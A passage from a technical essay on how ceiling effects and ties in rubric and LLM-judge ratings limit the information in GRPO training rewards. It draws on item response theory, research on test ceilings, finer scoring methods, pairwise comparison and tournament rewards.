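At quality 3, one criterion of difficulty 3 provides as much information as 23 criteria of difficulty 0. A rubric made only of easy criteria would need about 76 of them to match the new rubric at that quality. This is a reason not to lengthen a rubric by adding requirements that good responses already meet.

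A criterion can also be too difficult. For a response of quality 3, a criterion of difficulty 6 gives the same 0.024 as one of difficulty 0, because almost no response at that level meets the harder criterion. The example also assumes that someone can write three criteria at the right difficulty that still measure the same quality as the other seven, which the model doesn't guarantee.

### A judge that sometimes fails good responses

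In the two-parameter model, a good enough response meets any criterion almost surely. Real judges overlook things. The warfarin answer may list the signs of bleeding in its last paragraph, and the judge may still return a fail. Exam designers know a similar problem from able students who slip on easy questions, and Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added an upper limit for it. The resulting four-parameter model is

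$$P(q) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(q - b)}}$$

The upper limit $d$ is the pass rate for arbitrarily good responses, and the lower limit $c$ is the pass rate for arbitrarily bad ones. Lucky guesses can raise $c$ above zero in an exam, and a judge that passes responses it should fail can do the same in a rubric.

Information is still the squared slope divided by $P(1-P)$. If $L$ stands for the two-parameter probability and $c$ is zero, this works out to

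$$I(q) = \frac{d\, a^2 L (1 - L)^2}{1 - dL}$$

Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5% of the responses that meet a criterion, so $d$ = 0.95. At quality 3, the total information from the ten easy criteria falls from 0.24 to 0.04, and the standard error rises from 2.0 to 4.9. The information from a single criterion of difficulty 3 falls only from 0.56 to 0.51.

The difference arises because real failures are rare on easy criteria. A response of quality 3 truly misses an easy criterion about 1% of the time, while the judge wrongly fails it about 5% of the time, so four in five of the recorded failures are the judge's mistakes. On the hard criterion, half of these responses truly fail, and the judge's errors add only 2.5 percentage points. With this judge, one hard criterion gives as much information at quality 3 as about 120 easy ones, up from 23. The rubric with three hard criteria still has an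 information of 1.56 and a standard error of 0.80.

The judge's errors also break ties, which can make the grader seem to distinguish good responses better than it does. With $d$ at 0.95, the responses of quality 2 and 3 tie on the ten easy criteria only 35% of the time, down from 58%. The better one scores higher 43% of the time, but the worse one scores higher 22% of the time, up from 7%. GRPO turns all these differences into advantages, whether they come from the response or from the judge. A grader that spreads out the rewards of good responses may therefore be less informative than one that gives them equal rewards.

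On four data sets, Barton and Lord compared their extension with the model that has no upper limit. The extension fitted better on only two, and the students' ability estimates generally stayed the same. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, they tried limits of 0.99 and 0.98 on thousands of students and judged the changes too small to matter in practice.

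Their result is probably right for ordinary exams and misleading for a rubric near its ceiling. With $d$ at 0.99, the ten easy criteria lose 2% of their information at quality 0 but almost half of it at quality 3, where it falls from 0.24 to 0.13. Most students taking a well-designed exam sit near the middle of its scale, so the loss at the top affects few of them. Slips can still matter in computerized exams that choose each question based on the answers so far. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) showed that early mistakes by able students on such tests can lead to considerable underestimates of their ability, even after 45 questions.

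An upper limit also moves the point where a criterion is most informative. Magis (2013), in *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model*, worked out where this point lies in the general case. When $c$ is zero, it lies below the difficulty by

$$\frac{1}{a} \ln \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 8(1 - d)}}{2}$$

When $a$ is 1.5 and $d$ is 0.95, the shift is only 0.06, so a criterion's difficulty is still a good guide to where it is useful.

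Wrongful passes instead remove information about weak responses. With $c$ at 0.05 and no wrongful fails, an easy criterion keeps 95% of its information at quality 3. But a criterion of difficulty 3 loses more than four fifths of the little information it had at quality 0, since most of the passes there are now mistakes. Very hard criteria are therefore a poor choice for a weak policy, even if the judge errs only occasionally. *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* (2025) simulated an automatic scorer with extra wrongful passes, which inflated two-parameter ability estimates by about 0.3 units. GRPO would cancel an inflation shared by the whole group, but it can't restore the lost information.

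A low upper limit can come from a wrong reference answer rather than from the judge. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted the four-parameter model to the answers of 114 language models on seven benchmarks. Of the 19,164 questions they fitted, about two thirds had an upper limit above 0.999. Questions with a wrong reference answer typically had a low upper limit, because even the strongest models kept giving a different answer.

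Land and Bikel turned this into a test for bad questions. They fitted each question with the upper limit fixed at 1 and again with it fixed at 0, and flagged the questions that fit better with the limit at 0. A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged questions had wrong reference answers. The same test could find faulty criteria, such as the one with the outdated dose, but it needs responses from policies of widely different strength, which a single training group doesn't provide.

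### Ratings from 1 to 10

Judges that give a rating instead of separate verdicts need a model with more than two outcomes. The standard choice is the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969 and which Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply to language-model judges. It treats a rating as a series of thresholds. For each rating $k$ from 2 to 10,

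$$P(\text{rating} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(q - b_k)}}$$

where the nine thresholds $b_2, \dots, b_{10}$ increase. The chance of a rating of exactly 7 is the chance of at least 7 minus the chance of at least 8. If $P_k(q)$ is the chance of rating $k$ and $P_k'(q)$ is its slope, the information in one rating is

$$I(q) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{[P_k'(q)]^2}{P_k(q)}$$

Suppose the thresholds run from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and the discrimination is 3, chosen so that a single rating is about half as informative as the ten-verdict rubric at quality 0. The information stays close to 2.8 between quality −1 and 1, with a standard error of 0.60. It is still 2.5 at quality 2, the highest threshold, but falls to 0.41 at quality 3 (standard error 1.6) and 0.02 at quality 4 (standard error 6.7). At quality 3 the judge gives a 10 about 95% of the time, and a 10 yields no finite maximum-likelihood estimate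 of quality, for the same reason that full marks on a rubric yield none.

The top threshold depends on the judge as well as on the written scale. A lenient judge that gives a 10 to any competent answer has a low top threshold and loses precision above it. Choi and colleagues point out that one judge may use all five scores on a five-point scale while another uses only three.

In this model, adding finer marks between the existing thresholds gives almost no more information about the best responses. If the judge could give infinitely many marks between the lowest and highest thresholds, the information at quality 0 would rise from 2.8 to about 3.0, but at quality 3 it would stay at 0.41. One extra mark above 10, with its threshold at quality 3, would raise the information at quality 3 to 2.3.

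## What research on human tests found about ceilings and their repair

Statisticians call a score at a test's ceiling censored because the person's true level is at least the top mark, but how far above it is unknown. Psychologists and education researchers have measured how badly censored scores distort the conclusions people draw from tests. They have tried to repair the problem by adjusting the statistics afterwards or by giving the strongest people harder questions, which is the repair that language model training needs.

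### How capped scores mislead

Suppose true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and everyone in the top fifth gets the top mark. Liu and Wang (2020) calculate in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects* that the observed mean is then −0.11 and the observed variance 0.69. Deleting the capped scores makes both errors worse because it removes the strongest people. The mean drops to −0.35 and the variance to 0.58.

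A ceiling usually does little damage to a comparison between two groups with the same spread. In Liu and Wang's simulations of this case, an ordinary t-test kept its false-positive rate near the intended 5% and understated a medium-sized difference by about 6%. The errors are larger when one group varies more than the other. Liu and Wang gave two groups the same true mean, made one group's standard deviation 1.5 times the other's, and set a ceiling that capped 20% of the less variable group. The same ceiling capped 29% of the more variable group, so that group's average fell further. With 200 people per group, the t-test gave a false positive in 33% of runs. Deleting the capped scores raised that rate to 93%.

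Developers who compare two versions of a policy by average reward can make the same mistake. If one version writes more excellent answers and also more poor ones, a ceiling keeps the excellent answers from raising its average as much as they should, while the poor answers still lower it.

It can be hard to tell after a study whether a ceiling affected the result. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, recount a dispute about a 2008 experiment by Schnall, in which people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference. Schnall attributed this to a ceiling because many participants in both groups had given the top rating on a ten-point scale. Critics reanalyzed the data in several ways, including one designed for capped scores, and still found no effect.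 Another critic simulated ratings with the graded response model and estimated that the replication had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting the original effect despite the ceiling. The critics seem to have the better case, but by that estimate the replication had up to a 30% chance of missing the effect, which isn't negligible.

### Growth that seems to slow down

Repeated testing makes the problem worse, because people who improve run into the ceiling. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, simulated 200 people taking a test five times. Average true scores rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5, and a person's starting level had no connection with how much that person improved. Wang and colleagues then imposed three different top marks and analyzed the capped scores as if they were exact, repeating the exercise 500 times:

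| Share at the top mark on the last test | Estimated growth (true value 5) | Estimated correlation of starting level with growth (true value 0) | Runs that correctly chose a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 5.01 | 0.00 | 95.4% |
| 18% | 4.75 | −0.24 | 34.2% |
| 29% | 4.52 | −0.41 | 2.2% |
| 43% | 4.16 | −0.60 | 0% |

The false correlation arises because people who start high reach the ceiling first and have less room to show improvement. With the lowest ceiling, the variance on the last test also fell from 7.2 to 3.0, and the correlation between first and last scores weakened from 0.67 to about 0.60. The last column is the most relevant to training, because a policy could improve at a constant rate while its average reward on a fixed rubric flattened out, which would look as if training had stopped working.

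Wang and colleagues found a similar distortion in real data. They studied 608 adults who tried to recall the same twelve words four times in a row. By the fourth attempt, 44% of those under 40 recalled all twelve, compared with 16% of those aged 60 or over. Correcting for the ceiling changed the youngest group's estimated improvement from the smallest of three age groups (3.57 words) to the largest (4.30 words). The gaps between the groups are less than two standard errors in both analyses, so they don't support strong conclusions about age and learning.

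### Why averages often survive

A ceiling has surprisingly little effect on some uses of test scores. Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Value-Added to What?*, studied rankings of teachers by "value added", roughly how much more a teacher's pupils learn than similar pupils do with other teachers. They took the math scores of 30,354 fourth-grade pupils in San Diego, on a test with no sign of a ceiling, and capped them at different levels. When they capped the top quarter of scores, the new estimates for the 596 teachers still had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals. The correlation fell to 0.85 when they capped the top half and 0.77 when they capped the top two thirds. The harshest cap is plausible, since it made the scores about as lopsided as those on a real minimum-competency test in Texas.

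The best teachers' rankings changed most. Under the harshest cap, 76% of the teachers in the bottom fifth stayed there, but only 54% of those in the top fifth did, and 16% dropped to the middle fifth or lower.

Koedel and Betts call their findings generally encouraging, which seems fair for teachers. A teacher's rating averages over many pupils, and San Diego's classes mixed stronger and weaker ones, so under a mild ceiling most teachers had plenty of pupils whose scores could still rise. The reward for a single response isn't averaged over a group in this way.

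They also suggest a quick check for negative skewness in the observed scores. If true ability is distributed symmetrically, a ceiling compresses the top of the scores and leaves a long tail at the bottom. The check is less reliable for rewards because a trained policy's true quality may not be distributed symmetrically.

### Correcting the statistics

The standard correction, the Tobit model, goes back to a 1958 paper by the economist James Tobin. In its simplest form it assumes that true scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the test records each score $y_i$ accurately up to a top mark $c$. It then chooses μ and σ to maximize

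$$\prod_{y_i < c} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right) \times \prod_{y_i = c} \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. Each score below the top mark contributes its own density. Each capped score contributes the probability that a true score is at or above the cap.

A simplified example shows how assuming a normal curve can recover information lost to a ceiling. Suppose 31% of pupils get full marks on a test marked out of 20, and 16% score below 14. On a normal curve, 31% of people lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean, and 16% lie more than one standard deviation below it. So 20 is half a standard deviation above the mean and 14 is one below. Those six points span 1.5 standard deviations, which makes the standard deviation 4 and the mean 18. The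 raw scores, capped at 20, would have a mean of 17.2 and a standard deviation of 3.0.

The same assumptions give an average true score of 22.6 for the pupils with full marks, but they give every one of those pupils that same estimate. All capped scores contribute the same factor to the formula, so swapping two pupils with full marks doesn't change the result. A fuller model could include last year's results and predict a higher score for the pupil who did better then, but the difference would come entirely from last year's work.

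Within these limits the correction can work very well. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, it recovered a growth of 5.00 under all three ceilings, though this was close to a best case because they generated the data from the same normal model they then fitted. When Koedel and Betts tried a Tobit model on school averages, it raised the correlation with the uncapped estimates from 0.78 to 0.90 under their harshest cap. They still advise finding a different test when the ceiling is severe, partly because the exact cutoff on a real test is usually unknown and partly because some teachers may have no pupils below it.

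Standard Tobit regression assumes that all groups have the same spread. In Liu and Wang's example with unequal spreads, it cut the false-positive rate from 33% to 11%, still twice what it should be. Their method, which corrects each group's mean and variance separately, lowered the rate to about 3%.

Hujar (2022), in *Combatting Ceiling Effects*, ran a tougher test on real pupils' scores from MAP Growth, a computerized assessment that gives pupils questions from above their grade when they do well. Hujar capped the scores at about the highest level that a grade-level test could record, then used a Tobit model to try to recover the original growth rates, which were known from the uncapped scores. Among pupils at or above the 95th percentile, the model recovered between 21% and 62.5% of the growth lost to the cap, depending on age and subject. At or above the 98th percentile, the range was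 12% to 62.5%.

Hujar also found that capping scores reduced the share of variance that came from lasting differences between pupils. Among pupils at or above the 95th percentile, that share was 32% to 61% before capping and between almost zero and 21% after. A better estimate of the group's average growth doesn't recover those differences.

Šimkovic and Träuble distinguish the Tobit model's abrupt cutoff from scales on which equal improvements in quality produce smaller and smaller gains in score near the top. Most rubrics show this gradual compression. With the ten easy criteria from the previous section, a response that improves from quality 0 to 1 meets 3.2 more criteria on average, while one that improves from 2 to 3 meets only 0.4 more. A Tobit model would miss this compression because it treats a score of 9 out of 10 as accurate. An item response model accounts for the compression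 but, like the Tobit model, leaves responses with full marks tied.

### Asking harder questions

The other repair is to give able children a test written for older students. University talent searches in the United States have done this for about 50 years, according to *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025). The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018) illustrates this with three pupils who all have nearly perfect scores on a test for their own grade but get quite different scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam.

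If two pupils have full marks, but the weaker has a 98% chance of answering any further easy question correctly and the stronger has a 99% chance, then after ten more easy questions they are tied 75% of the time. The stronger pupil is ahead 17% of the time and behind 8%. On ten harder questions, where their chances are 40% and 70%, the stronger pupil is ahead 88% of the time, behind 5% and tied 7%. This comparison requires no assumption about how ability is distributed in the class, because the pupils' new answers differ.

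Noise can also spread scores out, so a wider spread doesn't show that a test is measuring real differences. The best evidence that above-level tests do so comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which is following 5,000 people over 50 years (Vanderbilt University, *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13*, 2007). Its participants took the SAT by about age 13. Medical Xpress (2007) reports that 50% of those who scored above 700 had a doctorate by age 33, compared with 30% of those who scored nearer 500. Only about 1% of Americans earn a doctorate. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, also followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1% over the long term, and looked at income, patents and university tenure as well as doctorates. Family background may explain part of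 the gap in doctorates, but a test that only added noise would not have predicted it.

A harder test can also change the apparent growth of the strongest pupils. Hujar found that, on MAP Growth, elementary pupils at or above the 95th percentile gained 0.27 points more per month in math than those below it. On North Carolina's end-of-grade tests, which contain no questions from above the pupil's grade, pupils whom the state had identified as gifted gained less than the others. A ceiling would produce this reversal, but the comparison is imperfect because the data come from different years and the able groups were chosen differently.

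Harder questions may also test something slightly different from easier ones. Koedel and Betts imposed artificial ceilings on one test instead of comparing an easy test with a hard one, because two real tests would also differ in content. Difficult criteria added to a rubric may likewise measure something different, and there is no 20-year follow-up to check whether they do.

### What carries over to rewards

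GRPO compares each response's score with the others in its group, so a correction that leaves the best responses tied does not help distinguish them. Suppose four responses score 14, 18, 20 and 20 on a rubric with a top mark of 20. Their advantages are −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. If a Tobit model replaces both top scores with 22.6, the advantages become −1.48, −0.36, 0.92 and 0.92. Training would then slightly discourage the second response but still reinforce the two best ones equally. A harder criterion that only one of them meets would separate them.

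A developer could try to separate responses tied at the top score by adding predictors to the Tobit model, much as last year's results can separate two pupils who both got full marks. A response has no previous results, so the predictors would have to be traits such as length or format, and rewarding those traits risks overoptimization.

Statistical correction could still help with monitoring by giving a better estimate of whether average quality is rising across checkpoints, or which of two policies is better on average. This requires enough responses to score below the ceiling to estimate the distribution. Once nearly every response has full marks, the result depends almost entirely on the distribution's assumed shape.

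Unlike a reward in training, a test score doesn't change what a pupil knows. If a school discovers in June that its test was too easy, it can give a harder one in September and still find out who the strongest pupils are. In training, the policy changes after every group of graded responses. Developers can save the responses and grade them again later with harder criteria, but by then the policy has already trained on the tied scores.

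Schools are a closer parallel to training, because they respond to scores. Hujar cites studies in which pressure from official tests led American teachers to spend more time on test preparation and to concentrate on pupils in the middle of the scale. Koedel and Betts note that one can see a ceiling as shifting the goal towards helping the pupils whose scores it doesn't affect. A ceiling on rewards similarly shifts the goal of training towards improving the policy's weaker responses.

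## Ties caused by the rating scale, and finer scores or direct comparison as a remedy

Some ties occur because the rating scale is too coarse to record a difference that the judge can detect. A judge that rates the two warfarin answers separately may give both a 9, yet pick the fuller one when it compares them side by side. These ties should be easier to fix than ties from saturated criteria, because finer scores and direct comparison don't require anyone to write a harder test. Both remedies work only if the judge can tell which response is better.

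### How often ratings tie

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges individually rate two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected. The ratings bunched near the top. On a ten-point scale, preferred responses often scored above 8, and some of the larger judges gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8.

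On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response the higher rating in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as agreement raises the figure to 92.6%. The judge therefore tied 42.5% of the pairs and put only 7.4% in the wrong order. The same subtraction for the ten-point scale, and for a weaker judge, gives:

| Judge and scale | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
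| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With a ten-mark scale, the share of pairs that Llama scored as ties fell by 15 percentage points, and about 11 of those points went to pairs it now ordered correctly. InternLM's share of ties fell by 35 points, but correct and incorrect orderings gained almost equally, so breaking the ties at random would have worked about as well.

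Finer scales did help a little in a different task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. After conversion to a 1–7 scale, the average error against human ratings was 0.44 with the two finer scales (0 to 1 in decimals, and 0 to 100) and 0.55 with the two seven-point scales. But the sentences ranged widely in sentiment and toxicity, so the result is weak evidence that finer scales would help separate responses that all score near the top.

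A judge may also leave most of a fine scale unused. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. The benchmark had 5,000 prompts with four responses each, all from Llama models, and 67% of the pairs within a prompt tied. Landesberg measured what this costs by the share of the possible gain that selection captures:

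$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's pick} - \text{quality of a random pick}}{\text{quality of the best response} - \text{quality of a random pick}}$$

The judge's recovery was 21.0%. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over all responses, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the variance, 74% for the judge and 81% for the labels, lay between prompts, so the overall correlation mainly reflects agreement about which prompts got good answers. GRPO can't use that agreement because it subtracts each group's average.

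Landesberg also rounded the scores to 20 levels. On the 3,741 prompts in that test, the tie rate rose from 65.1% to 65.2% and recovery stayed at 20.7%. Landesberg concludes that coarse scores are not the full explanation. That may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it, because rounding to 20 levels changes little when the scores already take about 20 values.

The reference labels are another reason for caution. Landesberg uses scores that an earlier project stored with the data, without changing them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to describe that project. It started from 5,000 prompts from the same website and had the same five sets of responses, and its reference labels were GPT-5 scores, not human votes. If these are the same labels, the benchmark tests how well a judge reproduces GPT-5's scores. That would explain why GPT-5.2 reached a recovery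 of 69.4% on a 500-prompt sample. It would also make the main result puzzling, because the main judge is listed as the same version of GPT-5 that produced the labels. This doubt affects comparisons between two ways of using a judge less than it affects the absolute figures, since both ways are measured against the same labels.

### Finer scores from the same judge

Before a judge prints a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and printing one number discards the rest. Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to recover what is lost. The first averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

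$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, p(i)$$

If the judge gives 8 a probability of 70% and 9 a probability of 30% for one response, and 60% and 40% for another, it will most likely print 8 for both, but the probability-weighted scores are 8.3 and 8.4. The second way is to ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The third is to train a probe, a small linear classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations just before it would give the rating.

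Weighting can help only a little near a ceiling. The ten-point judge from the section on item response theory gives a 10 about 95% of the time at quality 3. If its token probabilities follow the model's curves, its weighted score is 9.94 at quality 3 and 9.997 at quality 4. Weighting breaks the tie, but the gap is only about 0.06 points, so a small error in the probabilities could reverse the order.

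Girrbach and colleagues compared the methods on ten sets of response pairs. The table gives average accuracy, with ties in the plain ratings broken at random:

| Judge | Rating 1–10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
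| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighting raised the scores of three judges by four to six points but lowered Qwen3's score by ten. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, did not follow the prompts that the first two methods need. The probability of "yes" also suffers from crowding, since most of its values lie close to 0 or 1. Girrbach and colleagues tried probes on three judges, and they worked for all three. Probes need example pairs for training, but nobody has to label them. Probes trained with strong models' responses as good examples and weak models' responses as bad ones were almost as accurate on these pairs as probes trained on GPT-4's preferences.

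In a second test, closer to what GRPO needs, Girrbach and colleagues had the judges score responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting order with a ranking by GPT-5 Mini. Weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene. For Qwen3 it lowered the correlation from 0.40 to −0.15, so training on the weighted scores would reward worse responses. Each judge's weighted scores should therefore be checked against known preferences before they are used.

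Averaging several ratings estimates the same weighted score without access to token probabilities. Lail and Markham (2026), who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* on 1,753 prompts, each with one correct response and three worse ones. They counted a tie for first place as an error. Averaging eight ratings from GPT-5.4 cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5% and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Three ratings were enough for most of the gain. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points and ties fell by 15.9, so the gain in accuracy was 62% of the drop in ties. Breaking ties at random would have been right at most half the time, so the average carries information that random tie-breaking doesn't.

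Reducing ties does not always improve accuracy much. In a 500-prompt pilot by Landesberg, averaging five ratings cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Stretching the top of the scale

A cheaper idea is to leave the judge alone and apply a formula that spreads out high scores. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, do this when training a critic, a model that writes feedback on a policy's attempt. If the attempt scores $s_o$ and the revised attempt scores $s_r$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

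$$\ln \frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}$$

with η set to 0.1. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.15 then earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29. When they replaced the formula with the plain difference in scores, the 4-billion-parameter policy's result fell from 90.0 to 86.7 on a shopping task and from 82.9 to 78.6 on simulated science experiments. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the drops were 3.2 and 2.0 points. In these tasks the environment computes the score, so small differences near the top are real.

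Stretching the rewards with a formula cannot break a tie, because equal inputs give equal outputs. It can only change how much existing differences count. In the earlier GRPO example, the four rewards were 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. Replacing each reward $s$ with $-\ln(1 - s + 0.1)$ changes the advantages from −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4 to −1.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 1.6. The best response counts for more, but the middle two are still tied. If a group contains only two different rewards, stretching does not change the advantages, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it.

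The effect is larger when training maximizes the penalized reward directly. With β at 0.1, the gap between scores of 0.90 and 0.95 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scored response by 1.6. After stretching, it multiplies them by about 18. If the judge ranks the two responses in the wrong order, stretching amplifies the mistake just as much.

Landesberg tried a related correction on five judges, fitting an increasing curve from scores to labels. The overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points. Adding response length to the fit broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points. However, the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points, so length was a poor guide to which response was better.

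### Asking which response is better

Direct comparison avoids the rating scale altogether. In the Bradley-Terry model, the opponent's score takes the place of a criterion's difficulty, so the difficulty is always close to the response's own level when both responses come from the same policy. As the policy improves, the test gets harder without anyone rewriting it. If comparisons discriminate as sharply as the criteria in the earlier example ($a$ = 1.5), one comparison between two responses of quality 3 gives information of 0.56 about the difference between them. Ten easy criteria give 0.24 at that level.

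Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, using the same GPT-5 judge for both methods. Separate ratings produced ties in 59.8% of the pairs, and direct comparison in 3.9%. Recovery rose from 21.1% with separate ratings to 61.2% with comparison. Among the 3,662 pairs where the ratings tied but the labels did not, the judge chose one response 98% of the time when comparing them directly, with an accuracy of 78.5%. So in most of these ties, the judge could tell the responses apart, but its separate ratings did not show the difference.

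Two details make the result less impressive for training. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately bad, which raised recovery. Accuracy also fell from 94.1% for large gaps in quality to 66.3% for small ones, which matter most as responses converge.

Direct comparison gave mixed results for choosing the best of four responses. Landesberg pooled whatever comparisons were available for 3,741 prompts, and recovery rose from 20.7% with ratings to 51.3% with comparisons. Almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons, so Landesberg ran a stricter test with all six. Recovery with GPT-4.1-mini then fell from 26.2% with ratings to 12.3% with comparisons over 100 prompts. With GPT-5 it fell from 79.8% to 68.6% over 40 prompts, and comparison used about twice as many tokens.

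These samples are small, so a recovery figure is uncertain by about 15 points with 100 prompts and 25 points with 40 prompts, judging by the error margin in the main study. The stricter tests therefore don't show that comparison does harm, but they give no sign of the large gain seen on matched pairs.

### What comparison costs

Comparing every pair in a group of $n$ responses takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for a group of four, 28 for eight and 2,016 for 64, the group size used in *DeepSeekMath*. Rating takes only one call per response, and each call processes one response instead of two.

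Judges can also favor a response because of its position. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on pairs of passages that human assessors had graded differently. The models chose which passage better answered a search query. Swapping the order of the passages reversed the model's choice in 24% to 45% of pairs. When the choice was the same in both orders, it matched the human grades 85% to 93% of the time. The models' confidence did not help identify reversals, because it was above 0.95 in both orders for about three quarters of them.

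The usual safeguard is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. If a pair counts as a tie when the verdict reverses, many of the ties that comparison was supposed to remove come back. Larger judges may reverse less often, and ranking passages is a different task from ranking long answers, but a developer can measure any judge's reversal rate by swapping the order of responses in a few hundred pairs.

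Comparisons can also be intransitive: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Girrbach and colleagues list this among the reasons why comparison extends poorly from pairs to longer lists. Ordinary errors are enough to cause such cycles. If each comparison is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, 16% of triples form a cycle. A higher rate would suggest that the judge applies different standards to different pairs, perhaps accuracy in one and clarity in another. Each response in a cycle wins once, so counting wins produces a three-way tie. A knockout tournament produces a winner, but the winner depends on which two responses are compared first.

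### Tournaments as training rewards

Several groups in 2026 trained policies on comparisons within a GRPO group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, rank the responses in a tournament and give evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. They judge every pair in both orders and add up the scores. They also tested which tournament format needs the fewest comparisons, training a travel-planning policy with groups of eight. The last column gives how often judges preferred its plans to reference plans from stronger models:

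| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Each response against one reference response | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded format first compares each response with one that the policy writes by always choosing the most likely token, then uses the results to keep strong responses from meeting in the early rounds. It performed as well as the full set of comparisons with half the computation. The test set had only 250 prompts, so differences of two or three points between formats could be due to chance.

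In the main experiment, *ArenaRL* reached a win rate of 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO on separate ratings. That gap can't all be credited to direct comparison, because the tournament judge received the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the rating judge received only the final answer. On research reports, the win rates were 64.3% for the tournament policy and 25.2% for the GRPO policy, but the tournament policy also produced a valid report 99% of the time, compared with 17% for the GRPO policy.

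A cleaner test comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, who kept the judge, rubrics and training data fixed and varied only how the judge's decisions became rewards. Their tournaments shuffle eight responses into groups of two or four, advance the winners for a point each, and repeat the whole process several times. After two passes through the data, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored as follows on a benchmark of research reports:

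| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 32.1 |
| One overall rating | 32.1 |
| Rubric scores | 41.2 |
| Share of wins over all pairs | 50.6 |
| Rubric scores, with a different normalization (GDPO) | 50.7 |
| Best tournament | 55.1 |
| Average of ten tournament settings | 51.8 |

Comparison clearly beat both kinds of absolute score under ordinary GRPO. But GDPO, which normalizes each rubric score separately before combining them, did as well as comparing all pairs, so part of the problem may lie in how training combines scores. The best tournament led GDPO by 4.4 points, but the ten tournament settings led it by only 1.1 on average. Their scores ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 with no clear pattern. With groups of four, three repeats gave the worst score and eight gave the best. The same model judged both the training tournaments and the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning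 that judge's preferences.

Relative rewards also can't show whether the policy is improving, because the average reward stays about the same however good the responses become, so Yang and colleagues had to rely on outside evaluations. Ranks also leave out the size of a difference. In a group of eight, the top-ranked response gets an advantage of 1.5 whether it is far better than the others or practically identical to them.

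### Choosing opponents by their results

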